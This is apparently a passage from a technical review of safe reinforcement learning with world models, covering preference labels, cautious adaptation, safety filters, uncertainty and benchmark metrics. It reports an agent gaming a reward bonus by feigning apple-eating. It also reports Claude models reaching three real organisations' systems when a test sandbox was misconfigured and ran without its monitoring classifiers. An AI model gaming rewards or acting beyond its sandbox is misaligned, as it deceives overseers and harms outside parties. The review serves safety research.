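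The agent could still cheat despite the human labels. The researchers had added a bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, since this normally meant that the agent had just eaten an apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The method was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines to plan a 15-second episode.

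### Asking why one clip is better

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) introduced DROPJ, which replaces ReQueST's search for informative scenes with a person driving inside the world model. In their tests on a racing game, ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate one 50-step scene, and its best results required 75 scenes, or about four hours of waiting. With DROPJ, a person drove in the world model for five minutes and deliberately went off the road.

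DROPJ then shows the person pairs of short clips from these drives. The person marks each clip as safe or unsafe and, if both are safe, chooses the better one. The reward model is trained to predict the answers with a standard formula:

P(first clip is better) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. In ordinary preference learning, the target for this probability is 1 whenever the person prefers the first clip. DROPJ uses 1 only if the first clip is safe and the second is not. If both are safe and the first is better, the target is 0.75. If both are unsafe, it is 0.5.

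To match a target of 0.75, R₁ must exceed R₂ by about 1.1. With a target of 1, training keeps pushing the lead wider, even after a lead of 3 gives a probability of 95%. Driving faster is therefore worth a limited amount, while staying off the grass can be worth much more. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this priority for safety as a theorem, but their proof shows only that safety answers affect the reward model more strongly, and it sets no limit on violations. The labels also treat two unsafe clips as equally bad, even if one shows a wheel touching the grass and the other a long slide.

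Over ten test drives, the car trained with these safety answers slowed down for bends and drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on preferences alone. It also earned a lower score than the version that let the person call two clips equal. Answering 500 questions took 66 minutes, only four to seven minutes longer than giving preferences without the safety questions. The comparison with ReQueST is weaker evidence about safety, because in that version a new stretch of road earned 10 points and a step on the grass lost only 1.

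Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during training, while an ordinary agent that learned in the game itself spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. But they started counting only after collecting the world model's data. They had recorded 600 drives in the original game, some with deliberate mistakes, and 800 for a harder version with potholes and other cars. A physical robot would need similar recordings, though perhaps far fewer, since the car still drove reasonably well with a world model trained on 25 drives, but not with one trained on ten.

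The method tolerates many errors in the answers about which safe clip is better. Corrupting 60% of those answers lowered the score a little, and the car still almost always stayed on the road. Errors in the answers about unsafe clips did much more damage, and performance collapsed once more than 15% of those answers were wrong.

A second person, given the same 600 questions, disagreed with the first on only 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip, excluding pairs that either person skipped. Both skipped 172 of the 600, often because the generated images were garbled or the case was ambiguous. The ambiguous cases included cars close to the grass, where the agent most needs to distinguish safe from unsafe.

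In the harder version, designers could rank the hazards by giving each its own target. Lowering the target for collisions with other cars from 1 to 0.98 led to more collisions, as expected. The car also hit slightly more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

### Practising in many harmless settings

Designers can also vary the practice environment so the agent learns how much its surroundings can differ. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) compare this with an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly and turns wide until she knows how it handles.

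The CARL method first trains an ensemble of dynamics models in many simulated settings. For example, a car's width changes between episodes, and the agent isn't told what it is. The same turn may clear the kerb in a narrow car and hit it in a wide one, so the ensemble learns to predict a range of outcomes. In a new setting, the agent chooses cautious plans and keeps training its models on a mixture of new and old data. As the models adapt, the range of predicted outcomes narrows.

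Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of caution. The first scores a plan only by the worst half of its predicted outcomes. If a plan might earn 10, 8, 2 or −20 points, its ordinary average is 0, but its worst half averages −9. The agent would then prefer a plan that always earns −1. The second kind requires labels for catastrophic states during practice and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

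score = average predicted reward − λg

To calculate g, the agent takes the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step and adds up the shares. If one network in five predicts a collision at the third step and three in five predict one at the fourth, g is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The second kind worked better. The table shows its results in the hardest version of each task, after 10 practice episodes in the new setting, or 15 longer episodes for the robot hand. Lengths and sizes are in the simulators' own units.

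| Task | Range in practice | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4–0.8 | 2.5 | Failed in nearly every episode, but later than most other methods |
| Drive around a corner | Car width 0.05–0.1 | 0.2 | Fewest collisions, and the only method to complete the turn |
| Run with a disabled joint | Various joints | Front foot | Highest reward and fewest catastrophes |
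| Rotate two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026–0.027 | 0.029 | Fewest drops |

The driving agent slowed down and took a wider turn, and sometimes backed up to finish it. Caution about reward alone was much less reliable. On the running task, an agent with only this kind of caution earned about 750 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for an agent that adapted its model without any caution. With the robot hand, the agent that was cautious only about reward dropped the balls more often than the one without caution.

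In the pole task, caution helped the agent keep a very long pole up for longer than most of its rivals did. This raised its reward, but the pole still fell nearly every time. Delaying a fall would help little if each fall broke a real machine.

CARL's new settings were also simulations, and in most tasks they changed the same property that had varied during practice. An agent that has driven cars of many widths has some reason to be careful with a wider one, but it may have no reason to be careful with worn tyres if the designers never varied the grip. CARL also does not guarantee that what the agent learned will apply, unlike Roderick and colleagues' method for practising on similar but harmless moves.

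### Generated hazards for self-driving cars

Some road hazards are too rare or too dangerous to practise in reality. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's self-driving car company, described a world model that generates them as camera images and lidar data, which records distances measured with laser light. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

The model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo points out that a simulator trained only on its own cars' drives would cover a limited range of situations. The videos can therefore add knowledge of hazards that none of the cars has met. Engineers can describe a scene for the model to generate, rearrange the road layout and road users, or change what the car did in a recorded drive.

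Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic" and reports that its driving system has covered billions of miles in virtual worlds and nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads. It claims that the simulations prepare the system for rare events before it encounters them. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also presents the expected benefits as the company's claims.

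Waymo's announcement illustrates these claims with videos but does not report how closely the generated events match real ones or how many collisions the practice has prevented. It is good evidence that Waymo can generate rare scenes, but much weaker evidence that practising in them makes its cars safer.

The number of simulated miles is also hard to interpret. Engineers can simulate a thousand encounters with wrong-way trucks in an afternoon, but the car's success rate in them isn't its crash rate on the road. To estimate the crash rate, they would need to know how often such trucks appear and weight the simulated failures accordingly, as Uesato and colleagues did when they tested agents from risky starting positions.

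Waymo gives the example of changing a recorded drive to test whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The recording only shows how other drivers behaved when the car yielded, so the model has to predict how they would have reacted to the bolder move. If the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones would, a dangerous move will look safe.

### Emulated tools and escapes from the test environment

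Agents built on language models often act through software, such as email or a payment system. Developers can let them make mistakes with an emulated tool, which returns a plausible reply without carrying out the command. For example, an agent freeing up disk space might delete a folder of backups. The emulator confirms the deletion, but no real files are lost. Developers could then add the incident to a memory of past violations like the one Zhao and colleagues built for robots.

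The emulator can report a false failure or hide a real one. A real backup system might have refused the command that the emulator accepted. The emulator might also return an error where the real system would have deleted everything. Developers therefore have to check both the failures they find and a sample of the runs that looked safe.

Rehearsal protects other people only if the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside the simulator. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a configuration error had given the models access to the open internet. Anthropic was the second major AI lab that month to disclose real-world hacks by its own technology (Nolan, 2026).

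Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The models had kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Leaving them out does little harm in a sealed test, but here it exposed the organisations to models with fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic releases to the public.

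## When a model's prediction of danger can be trusted

Practice inside a learned model helps only if the model predicts hazards correctly, but it usually has the least data about hazards. An agent that avoids the stairs records no falls, so its model has few examples of what happens past the edge. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* explains that an agent must visit states that may be unsafe in order to learn an accurate world model, but can avoid every violation only if it has complete knowledge of the hazards in advance.

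*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a simulated car. The world model learned from recorded images, none of which showed the car inside a rectangular hazard zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the zone, the car jumped to a safe place outside it. A policy trained in this model could learn to treat the zone as harmless.

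A model trained on data without accidents can mistake a hazard for a safe state, but gaps in the data can also make a model too pessimistic. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model only on recordings of a car driving straight or turning left. Their system then classed a state as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

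### Forgetting in the world model

A world model can also forget a hazard, for the same reason a policy can. Once the replay buffer has deleted the delivery robot's early falls, the model may gradually come to predict that the floor continues past the edge of the stairs. Imagined practice then can't correct a policy that has also forgotten the hazard, because the rollouts no longer end in a fall.

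There is little direct evidence that later training makes a world model forget hazards. Drama, the agent that learned to park inside a world model, soon lost most of its ability to park at the first angle, but its success rates don't show whether the world model or the policy forgot. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, lists forgetting among the failures that can follow an update. The memory experiments it discusses compare how well different network designs recall earlier observations, but they don't test whether later training erases a hazard. A more direct test would set aside some recorded falls and check at intervals whether the model still predicts them.

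### Small errors over many steps

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors build up. Suppose every prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics stretch any existing error by a factor of at most K per step. The error is at most ε after one step. After two steps, the first error has grown to Kε and the second prediction has added another ε. After H steps, the total is at most

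ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1)) = ε(K^H − 1)/(K − 1)

When K is 1, the sum is simply εH. With a one-step error of 1 centimetre, the limits are:

| Stretch per step, K | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.6 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 1.6 m |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 11.8 m |

When K is 1.2, the one-step error would have to be about 45 times smaller for the error bound at 30 steps to match the bound at 10 steps. Real errors are usually smaller than the bound, because they partly cancel and don't grow by the full factor of K at every step. But K tends to be high where accidents begin. A small error in a robot's predicted lean grows quickly once the robot starts to tip, whereas an error in its position doesn't grow while it stands still.

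The bound also assumes that ε holds at every step of the rollout. If a designer measures ε during ordinary driving, the value will be too low for the edge of the stairs.

Short rollouts give a model's errors less time to build up. Nakamura and colleagues started each of the car's imagined rollouts from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps. However, the braking car described earlier needed 30 steps of warning, and Wang and colleagues caution that an accurate short rollout doesn't establish safety over a longer period. A learned value estimate has to account for what happens after the rollout ends, and that estimate also has errors.

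### How planning selects the model's mistakes

A planner picks the action sequence with the best predicted result, which favours sequences that the model rates too highly. Suppose it compares 100 plans that all have a true cost of 20, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 100 predictions averages about 7.5, so the planner will usually find a plan that appears to meet a cost limit of 10, although none does. With only ten plans, the lowest prediction averages about 12.3. A more thorough search therefore makes the chosen plan's prediction less trustworthy, even with the same model. Training a policy on millions of imagined steps is also a search, and it can find the same kind of error.

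A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the plans that the agent selects. They propose looking for "decision-critical" errors, which change a safety-relevant decision. For example, a two-centimetre error would count if it made a route along the stairs look safer than a detour, but an error in the colour of a wall usually wouldn't.

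Predictions of danger can also be unreliable when unsafe events are rare. If one state in 10,000 is a fall, a network that never predicts a fall is right 99.99% of the time. Missed falls add little to the average error, so training to reduce that error does little to correct them. The network can therefore underestimate the risk near the stairs even when its overall accuracy is very high.

### When the internal state omits the danger

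A world model's compressed internal state may leave out the feature that signals danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which replaces proposed actions that look dangerous, had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, but it let the wax overheat 85% of the time with the ordinary camera alone.

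Accuracy alone would have hidden much of the ordinary camera's weakness at detecting overheated wax. A classifier using its images could tell whether the wax was too hot with 87% accuracy. But its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues also estimated that the ordinary camera removed 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, while the thermal camera removed 80%.

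In rollouts, the camera-only model also predicted overheating where there was none in about 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one example, the camera-only model still predicted overheating after the robot lifted the pan. Such errors could make a filter that relies on the model less likely to lift the pan, because the model may not predict that lifting it ends the overheating.

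In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera-only model could recognise a spill once it had begun, but could not predict it. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Adding a touch sensor to the gripper reduced these misjudgements to one.

Kim and colleagues addressed the problem in the wax task by using the thermal camera only during training. The model then learns that temperature matters and has to be estimated, even though the ordinary camera shows it poorly. For the rice task, they adjusted the controller's caution based on how well the model was measured to predict spills. Both changes made the robot safer but more conservative.

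Information can also disappear after the camera has recorded it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) distinguishes this case from one where the camera never recorded the information. A second encoder trained on safety labels can recover a danger signal that the images contain but the world model's encoder drops. No encoder can recover a signal that the images never contained, so the robot then needs another sensor or a record of earlier observations.

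### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

The most common way to check a model's predictions is to measure the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, as SOOPER does to estimate epistemic uncertainty. But the networks usually train on the same data, so they can make the same mistakes where that data has gaps. For example, if no recording includes a glass door, every network may confidently predict that the corridor continues.

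Disagreement is also easy to confuse with chance. If five networks all predict that a dropped ball could roll anywhere within a metre, more data won't narrow the prediction. If each predicts a different exact spot, more data might. Seo and colleagues separate the two with the measure

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. In the first case, the two terms are equal and u is zero. In the second, the combined prediction is much more spread out than any single one, so u is high.

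A Gaussian process is a statistical model that provides an error bar with each prediction. The error bar widens with distance from the data, at a rate that depends on a similarity rule called the kernel. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, used this to expand a set of states known to be safe. The agent may enter a state s only if

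μ(s) − βσ(s) ≥ h

Here μ is the predicted safety value, σ is its uncertainty, h is the minimum acceptable value and β sets the degree of caution. The agent must also be able to reach the state and return from it without leaving the safe set.

For example, suppose a robot needs a floor grip of at least 0.4. With β at 2, the lower limit is the predicted grip minus twice the uncertainty. A nearby square with a predicted grip of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a lower limit of 0.5, so the robot may enter it. A square further away has the same predicted grip but an uncertainty of 0.2, so its lower limit is 0.3 and the robot must stay off it until closer measurements reduce the uncertainty enough. Turchetta and colleagues applied the method to a simulated rover that had to avoid steep slopes while exploring Martian terrain.

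Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extended the idea to unknown dynamics. They start with a controller that is safe in a small region and use a Gaussian process to find the states from which a policy will reliably bring the system back to its target. The agent collects data inside that region, which lets the region grow. In their simulation, the agent learned to balance a pendulum better without letting it fall over.

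These guarantees depend on the kernel. A kernel built for gradual change will extend the safe set too far if the floor ends suddenly. The method also needs a safe starting region. It suits small problems best because the standard calculation's computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. With camera images, it is also hard to define how similar two inputs are.

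### Safety filters in the internal state

Nakamura and colleagues built a filter for hazards that people can easily see but not easily define, such as sweets spilling from a bag. It works as follows:

1. A world model trains on recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour.
2. People label the images that show a failure. A classifier ℓ learns to give internal states a positive score if they are safe and a negative one if they are failures.
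3. Inside the world model, the agent learns a value V for each internal state z, along with a fallback policy that keeps V as high as possible.
4. In use, the filter predicts the state that would follow a proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

The value in step 3 follows the rule

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

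where the maximum is over the available actions and z′ is the predicted next state. V is therefore the worst score the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe from now on. A negative V marks an irrecoverable state, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In one simulated example, a robot knocked two blocks while reaching between them. The classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

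The researchers tested the filter in that task from 50 starting positions. They compared it with a safety critic of the kind used in SQRL, which trained in the same world model:

| Method | Success without a violation | Violation | Task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
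| Filter based on V | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter reduced violations from 18 runs to 10, which is a useful improvement but far from reliable protection.

On a physical robot arm, a deliberately poor policy that lifted an open bag of Skittles by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet with or without it.

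The world model had learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed someone spilling the sweets. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter protects only against outcomes the model can predict, so it needs some unsafe data. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the predictor had not learned how the stiffer bags move.

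### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues extended the filter to hazards missing from the data. They added an ensemble that measures the uncertainty u of each predicted step and changed the safety score to

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is an uncertainty threshold, unrelated to the one-step error above, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The score turns negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the prediction is too uncertain. The filter therefore steers the agent away from states that lead to either.

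u depends on both the state and the action, which matters because a check on the predicted state alone can miss danger. In the jumping car example, the predicted end state looked normal, so such a check would have found nothing unusual. When Seo and colleagues tested one on another car task, it rated 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for their own measure.

They then tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three. Each method ran from 1,000 starting positions:

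| Method | Success without a failure | Failure | Task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With uncertainty from lack of data | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| With total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Using total uncertainty, which counts randomness as well as lack of data, prevented slightly more failures but left the task unfinished far more often. The researchers also tested two standard methods, CQL and COMBO, which lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without setting a threshold for failure. Failure rates were 33% with CQL and 41% with COMBO, so a general penalty for unfamiliarity worked less well here than marking specific predictions as failures.

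The clearest improvement came in Jenga, where a physical robot arm had to pull a block from a tower. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the original filter and 8% with the extended one, even though the original filter had a stricter threshold. A replayed sequence has no task to complete, so this test doesn't measure how much useful work the filter would prevent.

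If the prediction for the fallback action is also uncertain, another version of the filter stops the robot and calls for a person. Stopping is sensible near a Jenga tower, but it won't help a robot that has already started to fall down the stairs.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Both filters need a threshold, and a method called conformal prediction can set one from held-out data. Mootz and colleagues describe a version that limits missed hazards. The filter gives every action a danger score and refuses those at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, designers collect n unsafe actions that played no part in training, rank their scores from lowest to highest, and choose the score at position k, where

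k = δ(n + 1), rounded down

A new hazard then has a probability of at most δ of scoring below the threshold and being missed. With 99 recorded hazards and a δ of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their scores. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though using one will usually block more safe actions.

In the formula, k must be at least 1, so a limit of 5% requires at least 19 recorded hazards, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. Stronger guarantees therefore require more hazard data, which is already scarce. The limit also applies to each hazardous action separately. If a policy proposes 20 hazardous actions and the misses are independent, a 5% miss rate gives a 64% chance that at least one gets through.

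The new hazards must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Training a policy against the filter could break this assumption, because the policy may learn to propose hazards that the filter misses. Wang and colleagues note that the calibration studies they reviewed don't establish that calibration holds for rare hazards in particular.

Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction differently, to set the threshold for counting a step as familiar. They had no examples of unfamiliar hazards, so they set it from familiar recordings. For Jenga, they used 30 recordings and chose the threshold so that, in at least 90% of new familiar recordings, at least 90% of steps would count as familiar. This limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many dangerous predictions count as familiar. In a car task, raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the filter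 rated as safe from 5% to 56%.

### What caution costs

A filter can stop every hazard by refusing every action, so Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse. They divide internal states and actions into small groups, called cells, and define the overlap as the fraction of safe examples that share a cell with a hazard. If 300 of 1,000 safe examples do, the overlap is 30%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 300 to stop every recorded hazard.

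Researchers compared three designs for a safety filter on a simulated navigation task, using the same planner and the same limit on missed hazards. The first added a classifier to an existing world model, the second included safety labels in the world model's training, and the third gave the filter its own encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap between safe and unsafe cases, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Some of a filter's caution can therefore come from a poor internal description of the situation rather than real danger, and designers can reduce that caution without accepting more missed hazards.

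Caution about unfamiliar states is harder to reduce because the agent avoids those states and so never collects the data that would correct its caution. If a robot has never driven on carpet, for example, its filter may keep it out of a carpeted corridor indefinitely.

In Seo and colleagues' car experiment, driving off the edge of the map was safe but unfamiliar, so a penalty for unfamiliar situations would have punished the car for escaping an obstacle in that direction. They switched the penalty off outside the map, but this required the car's true position, which a robot that relies on a camera wouldn't have.

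They suggest that future systems could use the same uncertainty score as a reward for exploration. The robot would then seek out the carpet instead of avoiding it. It would also seek out the places where its predictions of danger are least reliable, so this exploration needs limits like those in ActSafe and SOOPER. Alternatively, a person could drive the robot slowly over the carpet a few times to collect the missing data without relying on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

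## How much unsafe exposure is saved in practice

A robot can have fewer accidents in training because it behaves more safely or because it finishes learning sooner. Published totals usually mix the two effects:

cumulative violations = real training steps × violations per step

Steps imagined in a learned model don't count toward unsafe exposure, because they can't cause harm. Total violations equal the number of real steps times the violations per step, so a method that needs a tenth of the steps and has a fifth of the violations per step reduces the total to one-fiftieth.

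Suppose three delivery robots learn the same route:

| Robot | Real steps | Violations per 1,000 steps | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 million | 2 | 20,000 |
| Learns faster | 1 million | 2 | 2,000 |
| Behaves more safely | 10 million | 0.2 | 2,000 |

The second robot's tenfold saving comes entirely from taking fewer steps. During an hour of training, a person on the landing is in as much danger from it as from the first robot, and ten times as much as from the third.

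The benefit of training in fewer steps can also disappear after training. If the second robot's finished policy still causes 2 violations per 1,000 steps, its total will reach 20,000 after another 9 million steps of work, matching the first robot's total. If the finished policy causes only 0.1 per 1,000, those steps will add 900 violations.

LAMBDA, the agent that learned Safety Gym tasks from images, reduced unsafe exposure mainly by needing fewer training steps. The measured size of such a reduction depends on when researchers stop training the slower method. If a model-free method trains for 10 million steps but has an adequate policy after 3 million, a method that needs 1 million steps reduces training by a factor of three rather than ten.

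### What the benchmarks count

Safety Gym has 18 tasks with safety constraints, which combine three simulated robots, three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The layout changes in every episode. The robot has to avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, wrong buttons, and "hazards", which are circles on the floor with no physical effect. Ray and colleagues counted each step with any unsafe contact once, whatever the robot touched. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, so a robot could be unsafe for 2.5% of the time.

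They recommended reporting the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. They acknowledged that this choice was "potentially controversial", partly because averaging over a very long run can hide high costs early in training. Readers can multiply the rate by the number of steps to recover the total cost.

Safety Gym depends on software that lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym and added more robots, more realistic images and tasks with several agents. It kept the cost limit of 25 but added new kinds of cost. A walking robot can incur cost by moving too fast, and a robot hand by bending a finger joint more than 10 degrees to either side. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of the cost depends on the task, so a cost of 10 may be much more serious in one task than in another.

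Other benchmarks have different aims. *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym into a platform where researchers can add new algorithms. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) compares reinforcement learning with traditional control methods on data efficiency and safety, which correspond roughly to the two factors in the formula. *CRAX* (2026) is designed for speed, and *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage when robots handle objects.

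Meeting an average limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is weak evidence that a method avoids events that must never happen. A robot can meet the limit even if it spends every fortieth episode entirely inside a hazard. Over 10 million steps, the limit allows 250,000 unsafe steps, so meeting it cannot show whether a method would cause one death per million steps or none.

The limit also makes hazards easy to remember. If 2.5% of steps are unsafe, a replay buffer of a million transitions holds 25,000 unsafe ones, and more than half of all batches of 32 contain at least one. In the earlier example with 100 falls, only one batch in 313 contained a fall. Agents on these tasks are reminded of hazards often, so good results don't show that they would remember an accident from ten million steps ago.

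*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, reports how severely a robot broke a safety rule at its worst moment instead of adding up violations over time. If the limit is 10 newtons of force, a single push at 50 newtons scores worse than 25 steps at 11 newtons. This measure distinguishes slight violations from severe ones, but a short test can still miss a severe violation that happens rarely.

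### Comparisons with the same number of steps

When every method trains for the same number of steps, total cost differs only because the cost rate differs. Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms this way. Averaged over the 18 tasks, adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO cut both its cost rate and its reward by about 76%. CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward but cut the cost rate by only 35%. CPO also exceeded the cost limit on nearly every task, which contradicted the original CPO paper.

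None of the five algorithms had a replay buffer or a learned model. Ray and colleagues argued that model-free methods without a replay buffer are fundamentally limited because they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The researchers expected memory and learned models to help.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* contains a partial test of that idea. Its developers compared their own method, SPOWL, with several others after five million steps each. Comparisons among the others are more independent, because none of them was the developers' own. The table gives the average cost per 1,000 steps over the whole of training, with each method's cost limit per episode in brackets:

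| Task | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian (2) | PPO-Lagrangian (25) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goal | 16.0 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Same, with more hazards | 22.1 | 39.7 | 57.0 | 35.4 | 39.1 |
| Point robot, push box | 7.1 | 12.3 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 15.9 | 39.5 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Car, reach goal | 12.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 28.3 |
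| Doggo, reach goal | 26.0 | 24.9 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| Ant, reach goal | 21.8 | 22.0 | 63.8 | 46.6 | 59.8 |

SafeDreamer, which has a world model, aims for almost no cost, so PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2 is a fairer comparison than the version with the usual limit of 25. SafeDreamer incurred 31% to 74% less cost than the version with the limit of 25. On the four tasks where SafeDreamer earned a substantial reward, it incurred 28% to 44% less cost than the version with the limit of 2, and it also earned more reward. This saving is useful, but it means each step was less than twice as safe. The tenfold savings that model-based methods can achieve therefore probably come more from taking fewer steps than from making each step safer.

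The effect of memory is harder to see. CVPO is off-policy, so it can reuse old experience, unlike PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which are on-policy. With the same cost limit, CVPO incurred 6% to 31% less cost than PPO-Lagrangian, but it incurred more than CPO on five of the seven tasks. The three algorithms differ in many other ways, and hazards are so common in these tasks that long memory may make little difference.

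The comparison is also limited because SPOWL's developers had an interest in showing that existing methods fall short, and because they did not test SafeDreamer's camera-based version.

Implementations of the same method can also differ as much as different methods do. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations of several algorithms with older ones. On a task where a car presses buttons, CPO's final cost was 1.75 times the limit in their implementation and 3.65 and 3.30 times the limit in two others. For FOCOPS, another constrained method, the final cost was 1.21 times the limit in their implementation and 6.02 times in the original, where the agent also earned far more reward. A 30% difference between two methods could easily come from differences in implementation.

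A safety filter may reduce the rate much further. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium, provided they permit enough actions. Any unsafe experience used to build the filter should count toward the total.

An ablation, which removes one part of a system, can show more directly where a saving comes from. One ablation of SPOWL switched off planning and let the trained policy choose every action. Planning reduced unsafe steps during training most clearly in the box-pushing task, where predicting the box's movement helps the robot avoid pushing it somewhere awkward. On the simplest task, an agent that only planned was slow to learn which states were unsafe, because unsafe steps were a small share of its data. With the four-legged Doggo, planning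 reduced unsafe steps early in training because the robot could not yet control its body well enough to go anywhere.

This ablation removed only the planner, since the policy had also learned with the world model's help. The grid-world experiment by Prakash and colleagues comes closer to removing the model itself. In that experiment, starting with a model prevented many catastrophes even without a Blocker. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the replay buffer.

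### Faults on physical robots

Researchers have to define a violation before they can count violations on a real robot. *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) counts hardware faults that require a person to intervene. Its robot arm learned from camera images to push an object across a table, push one up a slope, lift a juice container out of a bin and turn a water bottle upright in its hand. The robot's controllers already limited speed, acceleration and torque, so a fault meant the robot had exerted dangerous force despite those limits.

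The researchers first tried MoDem, an earlier method that copies a few demonstrations and then explores by planning in a world model. On the slope, it pushed too hard and caused a fault within its first two exploration episodes. They concluded that a full test on the real robot was not feasible, so there is no MoDem fault count to compare with the new method's.

MoDem fails early because its model has only seen behaviour close to the demonstrations. The planner considers actions from the whole range of possible movements, and the model can't yet tell which of the unfamiliar ones are bad. MoDem-V2 makes three changes:

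1. It samples actions close to those of a policy copied from the demonstrations.
2. It transfers control to the planner gradually. The probability that the planner chooses the action starts at zero and rises steadily to one.
3. It estimates the value of each plan with several networks and lowers the score when they disagree.

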